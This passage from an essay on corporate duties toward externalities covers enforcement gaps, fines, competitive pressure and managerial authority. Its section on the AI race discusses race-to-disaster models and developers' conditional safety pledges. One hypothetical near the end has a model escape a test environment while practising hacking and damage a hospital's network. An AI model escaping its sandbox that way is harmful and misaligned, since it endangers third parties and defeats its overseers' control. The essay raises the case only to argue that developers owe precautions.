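Other diesel cars are a harder case. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, reported that modern European diesels emitted on average about seven times the European Union's nitrogen oxide limit on the road. The official test took place in a laboratory, and EU law let manufacturers turn down the emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. Some manufacturers interpreted this exception broadly. The EU's Court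 of Justice interpreted it much more narrowly in 2020, but before then a manufacturer could at least argue that it was complying. It could also find out what its cars emitted on the road, and the people breathing the fumes had not agreed to this. If running the controls more often would have cost less than the damage, then under the argument from efficiency manufacturers had a duty to do so, whatever the test measured.

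Some harms go unrecognised by everyone at first. *Governing Externalities* (Johnston, 2012) cites the economists Vatn and Bromley, who see externalities as basically novelties that people mostly recognise after producing them. It may take years to discover what an emission does. A firm has no duty to prevent a harm that nobody could have suspected, but it may have a duty to investigate whether its activities cause harm. Johnston wants the law to require companies to meet the people who believe they are affected and establish the facts with them. How much a firm should investigate depends on the likely harm and the cost of finding out. A firm that avoids a cheap test because it fears the result is more like Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, than like a firm that could not have known about the harm.

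### Pesticides and borders

De Bettignies and Robinson (2015), in *When Is Social Responsibility Socially Desirable?*, compare Friedman's view to asking a zookeeper to cage a lion rather than asking the lion not to eat the other animals. They object that a multinational may operate under many governments, or be too large for a government to control. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had revenues in 2011 of about half the Danish government's budget.

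Pesticide exports show that banning a product's use at home may not prevent harm abroad. EU farmers may not use paraquat, a weedkiller that can kill a person who swallows a mouthful, but manufacturers have been free to produce it in Europe for export. In 2020, the Swiss organisation Public Eye and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, reported from official export records that in 2018 EU countries, then including Britain, had approved the export of more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing substances banned from their own fields. Paraquat from a Syngenta factory in England made up a large part of the total. US law also lets manufacturers export pesticides that they may not sell at home, provided they label them and notify the buyer.

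A ban at home doesn't prove that exporting is wrong. Spraying DDT inside houses may be worth the risks in a country with malaria but not in one without it. With paraquat, the differences between countries often make the export look worse. A farmworker in a hot country who sprays without protective clothing may run a greater risk than the European farmer whom the ban protects. The exporter also can't use the common excuse that it didn't know about the danger, because the ban made the danger known.

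A lack of jurisdiction leaves the duty intact. It limits who can punish the manufacturer, but the chemical is just as toxic across the border. The importing country's approval carries some weight if its officials examined the risks to their own workers and decided that the benefits were greater, but much less if a few overworked staff relied on the manufacturer's data.

Governments can also understate their power. The importing country may have no power over a European factory, but the country where the factory is located does. France passed a law banning the production and export of such pesticides, starting in 2022. The manufacturers' trade association challenged the law, but France's Constitutional Council upheld it in 2020, ruling that the legislature could consider environmental damage abroad. Other governments with factories on their territory could have done the same.

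### Why legislatures fail to act

Legislatures are often slow. Von Kriegstein notes that regulators react late to new developments, so any complex economy will contain market failures that no rule has yet corrected. During the delay, nobody has decided that the harm is acceptable, and a pending bill does not protect the people being injured. A firm that knows about the harm should therefore act before the rule arrives. It may guess wrong about the rule's details, which is a reason to start with the worst and most obvious harms. The exceptions are cases where acting before everyone else defeats the purpose, such as Sweden's switch to driving on the right.

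A legislature may also decline to pass a rule because it expects firms to get around it. Johnston's example is Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. It aimed to spare taxpayers the cost of rescuing banks that had taken too many risks, and it gave riskier assets more weight in the calculation to discourage banks from holding too many of them. But capital requirements limited returns on equity, so banks moved lending off their balance sheets into hedge funds and other unregulated vehicles. In Johnston's view, the agreement led to more risk-taking and less transparency. A regulator might conclude that having no rule would have been better. A bank can't reason the same way, because the rule failed because banks evaded it, and evading a rule does not cancel what a bank owed the people the rule was meant to protect.

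The industry may also have paid to keep the rule weak. De Bettignies and Robinson model a firm that makes more profit, and does more harm, as it increases some activity. An honest government limits the activity to the level where profit minus harm is highest. A responsible firm then has no reason to stay below the limit, because it would lose more in profit than it saved the public in harm. Efficiency therefore requires nothing beyond compliance when a rule balances harm and profit correctly and firms obey it.

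In a version of the model where the government also values the money that lobbyists bring, firms always lobby at least a little for a looser limit. A firm may also lobby for a bad rule and then do better than the rule requires, because some employees care about the public and will accept lower pay for a job that lets them reduce harm. The worse the rule, the more good these employees can do and the more pay they will give up, so the firm saves more on wages.

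De Bettignies and Robinson cite research by Nyborg and Zhang in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a weak one. That fits the model, although the two groups could differ in many other ways. The public gains overall only if the government is easy to buy. Otherwise, lobbying wastes more than the firm's good behaviour saves. Even when the public gains, the good behaviour only partly fixes a problem that the firm helped to create.

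Industry influence therefore does not remove the duty. A firm that pays for a gap in the law does more wrong than one that merely finds it, because it also violates Heath's rule against opposing corrective regulation. Its voluntary restraint may also be less generous than it looks. If the chemical company lobbied away the containment rule and then spent $1 million on a weaker system, it would still be $3 million a year better off than if it had met its obligation.

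The reason that can defeat the duty is a considered judgment that the conduct is acceptable. Patents are the standard example. A drug company with a patent charges monopoly prices, which is a market failure, but legislators deliberately created the monopoly so that companies could recover development costs. Von Kriegstein, following Wayne Norman, treats this as a permissible way to profit from a market failure because the failure exists to correct another one. He thinks innovators often abuse the argument to demand stricter protection than they need. A legislature can make the same kind of judgment about a harm. If it studies an airport's noise, hears from the people under the flight path, and permits forty night flights because the region needs them, the airline that operates the fortieth has a good answer to their complaints.

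How good the answer is depends on how the decision came about. It is weaker if the legislators never learned of the harm, if the company withheld the evidence, or if the victims lived abroad and had no representation. And having no rule is not the same as having decided against one. (Whether an explicit refusal to legislate counts as permission is partly a question about democratic authority.)

Johnston argues that nobody can simply assume an uncorrected externality is efficient. According to Johnston, economists who share Coase's doubts about regulation have tended to assume that when no rule addresses a harm and the parties don't strike a bargain, the bargain must have been too expensive, so leaving the harm where it falls is efficient. Johnston replies that other things also prevent bargains.

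### When a fine looks like a price

The argument so far has depended little on whether a rule exists, but an unenforced rule does give the chemical company a second reason to install the system. Besides the harm to the town, it has whatever reason people have to obey the law. Von Kriegstein thinks there are good reasons to obey even bad laws, as long as they are legitimate and not egregiously unjust. The extra reason can be slight, though. If an old ordinance still requires a man with a lantern to walk in front of every delivery van, and nobody enforces it because it protects no one, a firm that ignores it wrongs nobody.

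In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel challenged even the duty to obey the law. They argued that the penalty for breaking a regulatory law measures how much legislators want firms to sacrifice to comply. On this view, a fine is a kind of price, and managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". They excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves from this argument.

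Easterbrook and Fischel's argument depends on penalties being set at the best level. The fine for the missing containment system would have to be $100 million to match the $10 million of expected harm, because the chance of being caught is one in ten. A company facing that fine would install the system if it cost $4 million and leave it out if it cost $12 million, and both decisions would be efficient. But the actual fine is $20 million. Penalties in an enforcement gap are not set at the best level, so even someone who accepts the argument should not apply it there.

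The fine also differs from a price because the company usually does not pay it. A shopper who takes ten loaves and pays only for the one the shopkeeper saw him take has not accepted the price of bread. If the chemical company regarded the fine as a fee, it would report the missing system every year and send the state $20 million, which is more than the system costs. Leaving the system out is profitable only because the company pays nothing nine times in ten.

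Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguishes a price, which is paid for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is imposed for doing something forbidden. Easterbrook and Fischel blur this distinction. Cooter thought officials should set prices when they can measure a harm but don't know how people ought to respond to it, and impose sanctions when they know how people should behave but can't easily measure the harm. If legislators followed this advice, the size of a fine would be poor evidence of how much damage they were willing to accept. Cynthia Williams added in *Corporate Compliance with the Law in the Era of Efficiency* (1998) that treating statutes as a price list undermines the authority of law.

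Some payments are prices, such as a parking charge or a Pigouvian tax on smoke. If the state taxed the chemical company $10 million a year for operating without the containment system, the company could pay openly and break no rule. It would choose to pay only if the system cost more than the tax, and then efficiency would not require the system. But the money would go to the treasury, and the people living next to the gas would still bear the risk of a leak. Anyone who thinks victims have a right to compensation would say the company still owes them something.

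## Does the duty bind a firm whose rivals ignore it?

The chemical company could install its containment system regardless of what other firms did. Most firms have competitors, though, and a competitor that leaves out a precaution can charge less. Suppose the crate factory's owner has a rival across the river who burns the same fuel without a filter. The owner makes about 16,700 crates a year, and her smoke does $3 of damage per crate, or about $50,000 in all. The $20,000 filter adds about $1.20 to the cost of each crate. If she raises her price above $10, her buyers will switch to the rival. If she doesn't, the money comes out of her profit, which may not cover it.

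Someone might think that competition releases a firm from the duty because the firm would lose business, because the pollution would only move to a rival's site, or because correcting one fault in a faulty economy can make things worse. These are different objections, and some of them succeed against some duties.

### The careful firm loses business

William Baumol and Sue Anne Batey Blackman took the point about lost business further in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* (1991). In a perfectly competitive market, prices fall until they only just cover costs, so a firm that spends money on anything its customers won't pay for makes a loss and eventually closes. Firms therefore have less room to act on conscience the closer a market comes to economists' ideal of perfect competition.

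Heath accepts the prediction. Endörfer and Larue quote him as saying that a firm which unilaterally followed his rules would be "quickly eliminated from the marketplace". But he denies that other people's failure to meet an obligation cancels anyone else's. Competition can provide an excuse, which, unlike a justification, leaves the act wrong but reduces or removes the blame. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, cites Heath's example of a regulatory loophole that all of a firm's competitors exploit. Heath says that joining them isn't right, but that the firm may have a reasonable excuse.

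In *"But Everyone Else Is Doing It"* (2018), Heath adds that a firm may use the excuse only if it is trying to bring its rivals into line, for instance by supporting regulation that would bind them all. An owner who skips the filter because the factory across the river does, and then pays a lobbyist to fight a law requiring filters, has no excuse.

The excuse also depends on how much care would cost the firm. Baumol's argument is about perfect markets, and few firms operate in such markets. If buyers like the owner's crates, or her factory is closer to them, she may keep most of her customers and earn less. A duty to pay for a filter already involves earning less, so lower earnings alone can't excuse her from paying.

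The case is harder when the firm might close. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* gives the example of a small business that takes much of its income in cash and whose competitors hide their cash income from the tax authorities. If margins are slim, the owner may find it very hard to pay all the tax she owes. She has a fair complaint against the competitors who cheat, but she would have no such complaint if they all paid and she still couldn't afford the tax. Similarly, if customers wouldn't pay for cleanly made crates even when every factory had a filter, the crates would not be worth what they cost, and the factory ought to close.

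### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

The owner's factory is North and its rival is South. Each can fit a filter or go without. In the table below, a higher number means the people running a factory like the outcome better, counting both their profit and any discomfort about the smoke. North's number comes first.

| North | South | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Filter | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
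| Filter | No filter | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| No filter | Filter | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| No filter | No filter | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, North does better without a filter whatever South does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if South has one, and 1 instead of 0 if South doesn't. South reasons the same way, so neither fits a filter and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both fitted one.

The assurance game changes only the reward for being the one dirty factory, which falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because buyers start to shun it. North now does best by matching South. If *q* is the probability that South fits a filter, North can expect *3q* from fitting one and *2q + (1 − q)*, or *q + 1*, from going without. So North fits a filter if it thinks South is more likely than not to do the same.

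In an assurance game, mistrust is the only obstacle, so North will install a filter once South shows it has done so. In a prisoner's dilemma, North would still prefer to go without a filter after seeing South's. It will install one only if a law, a binding contract or a fine changes the payoffs, or if its managers have a strong enough sense of obligation to give up the extra point.

A conditional duty to fit a filter if South does would not lower North's payoff in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would lower North's payoff by one point and forbid North to exploit South's good behaviour. But in both games, the two factories could accept this duty and never fit a filter without violating it, because each must act only if the other does. A conditional duty is therefore nearly worthless unless firms also have a duty to help bring the condition about.

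The table also leaves out the households. Suppose each dirty factory costs them 5 points. When South has no filter, fitting one costs North a point and saves the households 5, so North's duty can survive South's refusal. (The saving would be smaller if South took North's customers and made more smoke.)

The numbers also hold only if both factories would rather both have filters than neither. If their managers don't mind the smoke, the factories are better off without filters, and their only conflict is with the town. So an executive who says that competition traps the whole industry in a prisoner's dilemma is claiming that the industry would welcome a rule binding everyone. People can check this claim when a legislature proposes such a rule.

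### If somebody else would do it anyway

Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, said in 2015 that no bank could have stopped the bubble that ended in Ireland's banking crash. If his bank had stopped lending, he said, its competitors would have lent to the disappointed borrowers within a week. One can test such claims about the effect of restraint with arithmetic.

Suppose five firms each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If one firm stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, provided no other firm takes its place. The other rows show what happens if one does.

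| What the fifth firm and its rivals do | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| All five carry on | 4.9% |
| One stops and nobody replaces it | 3.9% |
| One stops and equally careful rivals take over half its activity | 4.4% |
| One stops and an equally careful rival takes over all of it | 4.9% |
| One stops and a rival takes over all of it at twice the risk | 5.9% |

Let *p* be the risk if the firm does the work, *p′* the risk if a rival does the same work, and *r* the share of the work that rivals take over if the firm stops. Stopping reduces the total risk, roughly, if *rp′* is less than *p*. If rivals are twice as dangerous as the firm, stopping helps only if they take over less than half of the work.

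Even a reduction in risk of roughly one percentage point is worth about $960 million a year if the disaster would cost $100 billion. Each of the five firms could truthfully say that the world would still be dangerous without it, but if all five acted on that reasoning, together they would create the whole 4.9% risk.

Gleeson's claim that competitors would have taken over the lending implies that *r* was close to 1. That may have been true of any one borrower, but rivals could have replaced all of a large bank's lending only if they had enough money. He also said that stopping would have hurt his bank less than the crash eventually did. A firm that is losing customers has a strong incentive to believe that its rivals will replace it completely, so outsiders shouldn't take its word for it.

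The risks may not be independent either. If all five firms use the same method, and the method has a 1% chance of being disastrous whoever uses it, then stopping one firm doesn't reduce the risk. But the total risk would also be only 1%, rather than the 4.9% it would be if the risks were independent.

The argument from replacement is much stronger against a duty to stop an activity than against a duty to make it safer. If one of the five firms stays in business and halves its own risk, the total risk falls to 4.4%. A rival can take over the firm's customers, but it can't cause the accident that the firm prevented at its own plant. Replacement matters only to the extent that the cost of the precaution drives customers away.

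Some philosophers would object to settling the matter this way. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Judged by outcomes alone, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the important fact that George would be the one making the weapons. Anyone who bases the duty on people's rights can similarly reply to the factory's owner that South's willingness to poison the households doesn't give North permission to do so.

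### Correcting one failure among many

The remaining objection rests on a result that Lipsey and Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If one of the conditions for an efficient market fails and nobody can fix it, meeting all the others does not generally produce the best available outcome.

Suppose the crate maker has no rival and charges a monopoly price of $12, which happens to equal what a crate costs society, $9 in wood and labour plus $3 in smoke damage. People therefore buy a crate only if it is worth at least $12 to them. A regulator then breaks up the monopoly, and the price falls to $9. People start buying crates that they value at $10 and that cost society $12, so correcting the monopoly has made the smoke problem worse.

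Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, uses the theory against Heath. Steinberg argues that nobody can draw substantive ethical guidance from the conditions for perfect competition, because they don't hold and the best result in an imperfect market doesn't come from satisfying as many of them as possible. Moriarty gives the example of a government that already subsidises gas, oil and coal, where subsidising solar power as well might do more good than removing one of the old subsidies. He also points out that McMahon, who first derived moral rules from these conditions, conceded that they had only indirect relevance to most real business situations.

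Heath replies that the theory of the second best rules out sweeping generalisations but allows judgments about particular markets, where his imperatives serve as rules of thumb. He bases those judgments on the gains from individual exchanges, a standard already shown to be too weak by the case of the overcharging monopolist. Moriarty answers that if Heath instead appeals to the effect on society as a whole, the problem of the second best returns, because one more tariff might improve an economy already full of them.

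The problem of the second best arises in practice when a clean factory loses its customers to a dirtier one, and a town can see and smell the resulting pollution. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a *Cato Journal* article, goes too far in dismissing the theory as useful for blackboard demonstrations but not for public issues.

But the theory implies only that correcting a failure *may* make matters worse, and sometimes one can show that it won't. If the monopolist fits the filter, each crate costs society $10.20 instead of $12, a saving of $1.80. Even if she adds the full $1.20 to her price, each crate she no longer sells was worth at most $1.20 more to its buyer than it cost society. The filter therefore does more good than harm unless she loses at least 60% of her sales. Steinberg's objection is serious for Heath's imperatives about tariffs and monopolies, whose effects spread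 through the whole economy, but it is much weaker against a precaution that prevents a large, direct harm at low cost.

### The race to build AI

Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes competition between frontier developers as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that moves computing power and money from making its models more capable to making them safer may fall behind, and being first could bring customers, capital and geopolitical influence. So each company cuts corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. He quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, as saying that he used to drag his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

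Even if that shows Musk couldn't have stopped AI by staying out, joining could still have been harmful. In the earlier example, a sixth firm with the same 1% risk would raise the total risk from 4.9% to 5.9%, unless it took work away from the other five or made them more careful.

The best-known formal model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

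Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team has to reduce its safety to just under *s − Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s − Δ* to it, while losing is worth *(1 − e)s*, so it will overtake if *es* is greater than *Δ*. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore have a safety level of at most *Δ/e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. If instead no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ/(ne)*, up to the maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Letting the two teams see each other's capabilities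 raises their chance of disaster from 50% to 67% on average, because a team that knows it has a close rival takes more risks.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and a single choice of safety level, and any added safety slows a team down. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and some safety work also improves the product. The teams in the model also can't make agreements. More basically, the equilibrium describes what self-interested teams would do, and a firm can't use that as proof that it was right to do the same. Enmity is also partly a choice. An executive who persuades himself that a rival's success would be almost as bad as a disaster will take more risks to stop the rival from winning.

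The payoffs can also be changed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer has some reason to want the others to be careful. Ben Gil Friedman proposes a way to strengthen that reason. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Each would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals and agree on safety practices with them, which would bring the race closer to an assurance game.

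### Promises that depend on rivals

The AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A footnote in the October 2024 version made an exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since its addition to the risk would then be small. But it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. The footnote comes close to Heath's view that a firm may use competition as an excuse only while it tries to bring its rivals under a common rule.

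In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition has some merit. In the race model, a lead allows a team to be careful, and a pause is the form of restraint that a rival can most easily cancel out. But if three developers are level and all have this policy, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. Each keeps its promise, just as two factories can each promise to fit a filter if the other does, and neither fits one. The condition fails in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

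Other developers had already written similar conditions. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because some measures do society little good unless everyone takes them.

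OpenAI's condition is the more demanding, since it requires a public announcement and an assessment of the total risk. But its effect depends on how firms interpret the word "meaningfully". Each of the five firms in the earlier example adds only about one percentage point and could decide that this was not a meaningful increase.

In July 2026, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* discussed joint restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else.

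*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

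A company's agreement that everyone should slow down is weak evidence of good faith, because in a prisoner's dilemma every player would like the others to. The promise about evaluators is better evidence, because it requires the company to give up some secrecy and gives rivals a way to check whether it is as careful as it claims. But *Racing to the Precipice* suggests some caution about what the evaluators publish. A developer may be reassured to learn that a rival has good safeguards, but it may hurry if it learns that the rival has almost caught up.

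### Does competition law prevent joint restraint?

If firms can't safely hold back alone, the natural remedy is to agree to hold back together, but competition law makes this risky. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018) explain in *Doing Good Together* that, on a purely economic reading of the law, such agreements between competitors are suspect even when the firms mean well, because they may raise prices and leave consumers worse off.

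In 2015, the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to replace the cheapest intensively reared chicken with birds raised in better conditions. It estimated that the improvements were worth €0.82 a kilo to shoppers and would cost them €1.46. The chickens' welfare counted only as far as shoppers would pay for it. A test like this handles externalities poorly, because the people an agreement would protect may not buy the product. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow firms to count wider benefits, but only where the beneficiaries largely overlap with the buyers.

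US courts judge many agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. Ben Gil Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between AI developers would plausibly pass, though he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a reason to want one. The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that this would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful.

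A shared safety test or an agreement to exchange safety research is therefore easier to defend than an agreement not to release a stronger model before next summer. A coordinated slowdown would need this last kind of agreement, which limits output and can be defended only by arguing that competition endangers the public.

Competition law can also protect the careful firm. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In the United States, competitors are generally free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. Developers who fear that antitrust law forbids them to agree to slow down can therefore still ask Congress together to require it.

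### What a firm owes regardless of its rivals

A firm has an unconditional duty to take a precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, works whether or not anyone else takes it, and leaves the firm able to stay in business. The owner's filter meets this description if enough of her buyers stay. Many precautions a frontier developer can take internally also meet it, such as checking that a test environment is sealed before letting a model practise hacking in it. If the model escapes and damages a hospital's network, the developer can't excuse itself by saying that a rival's model would have attacked the same hospital that night.

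The duties not to hide a danger, mislead regulators or fight a corrective law don't depend on what rivals do either, and neither does the duty to seek assurance that rivals will stop too. A firm that would stop if others did should say so, specify what assurance it would accept, and let outsiders verify its own conduct. These steps cost far less than stopping, and a firm that skips them could too easily keep its conditional promise without ever stopping.

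Pausing, or staying out of an activity altogether, is different. On the efficiency argument, a firm has no duty to pause if a rival would take over all of the work at the same or greater risk. It has a duty if rivals would take over only a little of the work or would be safer. Such a duty is more likely when the firm is well ahead and no rival can yet do what it does. The firm should have to show that rivals would replace it, since it profits from believing so. A defender of rights may reject even that excuse if the work exposes people to a serious risk of death that they never agreed to bear.

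## May managers act on such a duty, and by what authority?

If the chemical company ought to install its containment system, a manager has to approve the $4 million a year. She probably owns very little of the company, and no voter chose her. Milton Friedman objected that such a manager would be spending other people's money and making public policy without the authority to do so.

### Whose money is it?

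Friedman's first objection is that the manager is spending other people's money. If the system lowers profits, she is spending the stockholders' money. If it raises prices or lowers wages, she is spending the customers' or the employees' money. The owner of the crate factory could reply that the money is hers, but a hired manager can't.

Von Kriegstein argues that the duty not to gain from the market by imposing costs on outsiders falls first on shareholders, because they seek the gain. Managers inherit the duty as the shareholders' agents. Under what Kenneth Goodpaster called the nemo dat principle, after a legal maxim that nobody can give what they do not have, you can't ethically hire someone to do what you couldn't ethically do yourself. If the shareholders couldn't ethically run the plant without the system, they can't authorise a manager to do so.

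On this view, the shareholders never had a rightful claim to the $4 million. Like an executor who pays a dead man's debts before dividing his estate, the manager isn't giving away other people's money. She also can't plead a conflicting duty of loyalty to her employers, since a loyal agent doesn't involve them in wrongdoing.

Most shareholders know nothing about storing gas, and some may not care whether it harms anyone. Von Kriegstein replies that people who rely on managers to make money for them can also rely on managers to keep them out of wrongdoing. A manager who says that her shareholders want profit by any means, however immoral, is calling them crooks, and if she is right, she has a reason to resign.

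This is a good answer to Friedman, but the duty can't come only from the shareholders. Suppose they all agreed to leave the system out. A manager who knowingly ran the plant that way would still wrong the townspeople, just as a driver who speeds through a village on his employer's orders wrongs the people he endangers. Von Kriegstein mentions another view, that the duty binds everyone who takes part in market transactions, and it fits such cases better. Friedman's objection fails on either view, but it still applies to a manager who gives the town a park, because the shareholders didn't owe the town one.

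Rauterberg raises a more practical problem, which is that owners can replace managers who cost them money. He imagines ExxonMobil's managers deciding to price in the climate damage from the company's products at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, or roughly 75 cents per gallon of petrol. The share price would plummet, and existing shareholders, or new ones who had bought in cheaply, would soon fire the managers and reverse the policy. Von Kriegstein thinks people exaggerate this threat, since boards will often listen to a manager who says "we don't want to be that kind of company". Both may be right, because a large company can absorb the cost of a containment system much more easily than a charge on everything it sells. The prospect of being fired limits what a manager can achieve, but it doesn't show that she lacks the authority to try.

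### What shareholders want

Friedman said that executives should follow the owners' desires, which would "generally" be to make as much money as possible. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that executives should follow the owners' desires but question whether owners generally want as much money as possible. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some of them pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. A shareholder who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want her company to do the same.

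Friedman's followers would say that the company should make the money and let the shareholder decide which good causes to support. Hart and Zingales agree when the cause is a charity, because she can give to it as easily as the company can. But damage is often inseparable from production, as in their example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Paying the profits to shareholders who then campaign for gun control may do less good than not selling the magazines. Likewise, a shareholder in the chemical company can't use her part of the $4 million to install a containment system at a plant she doesn't control.

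In their model, a company can be clean or dirty. The dirty choice earns more profit but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight *λ* between 0, if she cares only about money, and 1, if she counts it in full. She votes for the clean choice if

*λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d*

The containment system costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of expected damage, so a shareholder votes for it if her *λ* is above 0.4. In Hart and Zingales's example, the clean choice earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. A shareholder gives up the extra $50 only if her *λ* is at least five-sixths.

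The same shareholders may still sell their shares to a bidder who plans to make the company dirty. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it turns dirty. A bidder offers $120 million and announces that, once he has control, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price based on $110 million. A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't settle the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and takes the higher price. The bid succeeds even if most shareholders would have voted against it. Nobody has a financial incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because the buyer would have to pay $150 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million.

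Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They note that US law has since made such bids very difficult, but they think some drift continues because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy.

A vote would show that managers often have the owners' permission to spend money on outsiders' safety, but it can't settle whether they ought to. If most of the chemical company's shareholders had a *λ* of 0.3, they would vote against the containment system, and Hart and Zingales would have no grounds to tell the managers to install it. Von Kriegstein's argument better protects the townspeople, who don't get a vote, because shareholders can't use a vote to give themselves a permission they never had.

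### What US corporate law permits

Martin Shkreli, the chief executive of Turing Pharmaceuticals, raised the price of the drug Daraprim about fifty-fold in 2015. According to a news report that Hart and Zingales quote, he said a Delaware law required him to maximise his shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong. Delaware law matters because many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there.

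Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. Directors who install the containment system can say that it protects the company's reputation and reduces the risk of lawsuits, and a judge won't check whether those benefits justify the expense. Rauterberg quotes the legal scholar Einer Elhauge, who found that managers have always had some legal discretion to sacrifice profits in the public interest. No US state statute imposes a duty to maximise profit.

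Courts have ruled against directors who openly rejected shareholders' interests. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), Michigan's highest court held that directors may not run a company primarily for the benefit of people other than its shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect its community-minded culture from future owners. Hart and Zingales explain in *The New Corporate Governance* how court decisions have sustained the focus on shareholder value despite its economic weaknesses. In practice, directors can still do a great deal for outsiders if they can plausibly claim that it benefits the company in the long run.

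Directors' discretion does not include knowingly breaking the law, even if they expect the company to profit. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners, and shareholders accused the directors of putting profit ahead of mine safety laws. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, wrote in the resulting case that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Delaware therefore rejects Easterbrook and Fischel's advice to treat fines as prices. If a statute requires the containment system and nobody enforces it, directors who deliberately leave it out breach their duty to the company. If no statute requires it, they may generally choose whether to install it.

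A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the Delaware rules. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The people affected can't sue to enforce this requirement. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can sue. In a private company worth $80 billion, 2% would be $1.6 billion. Courts also defer to the directors' judgment about the balance.

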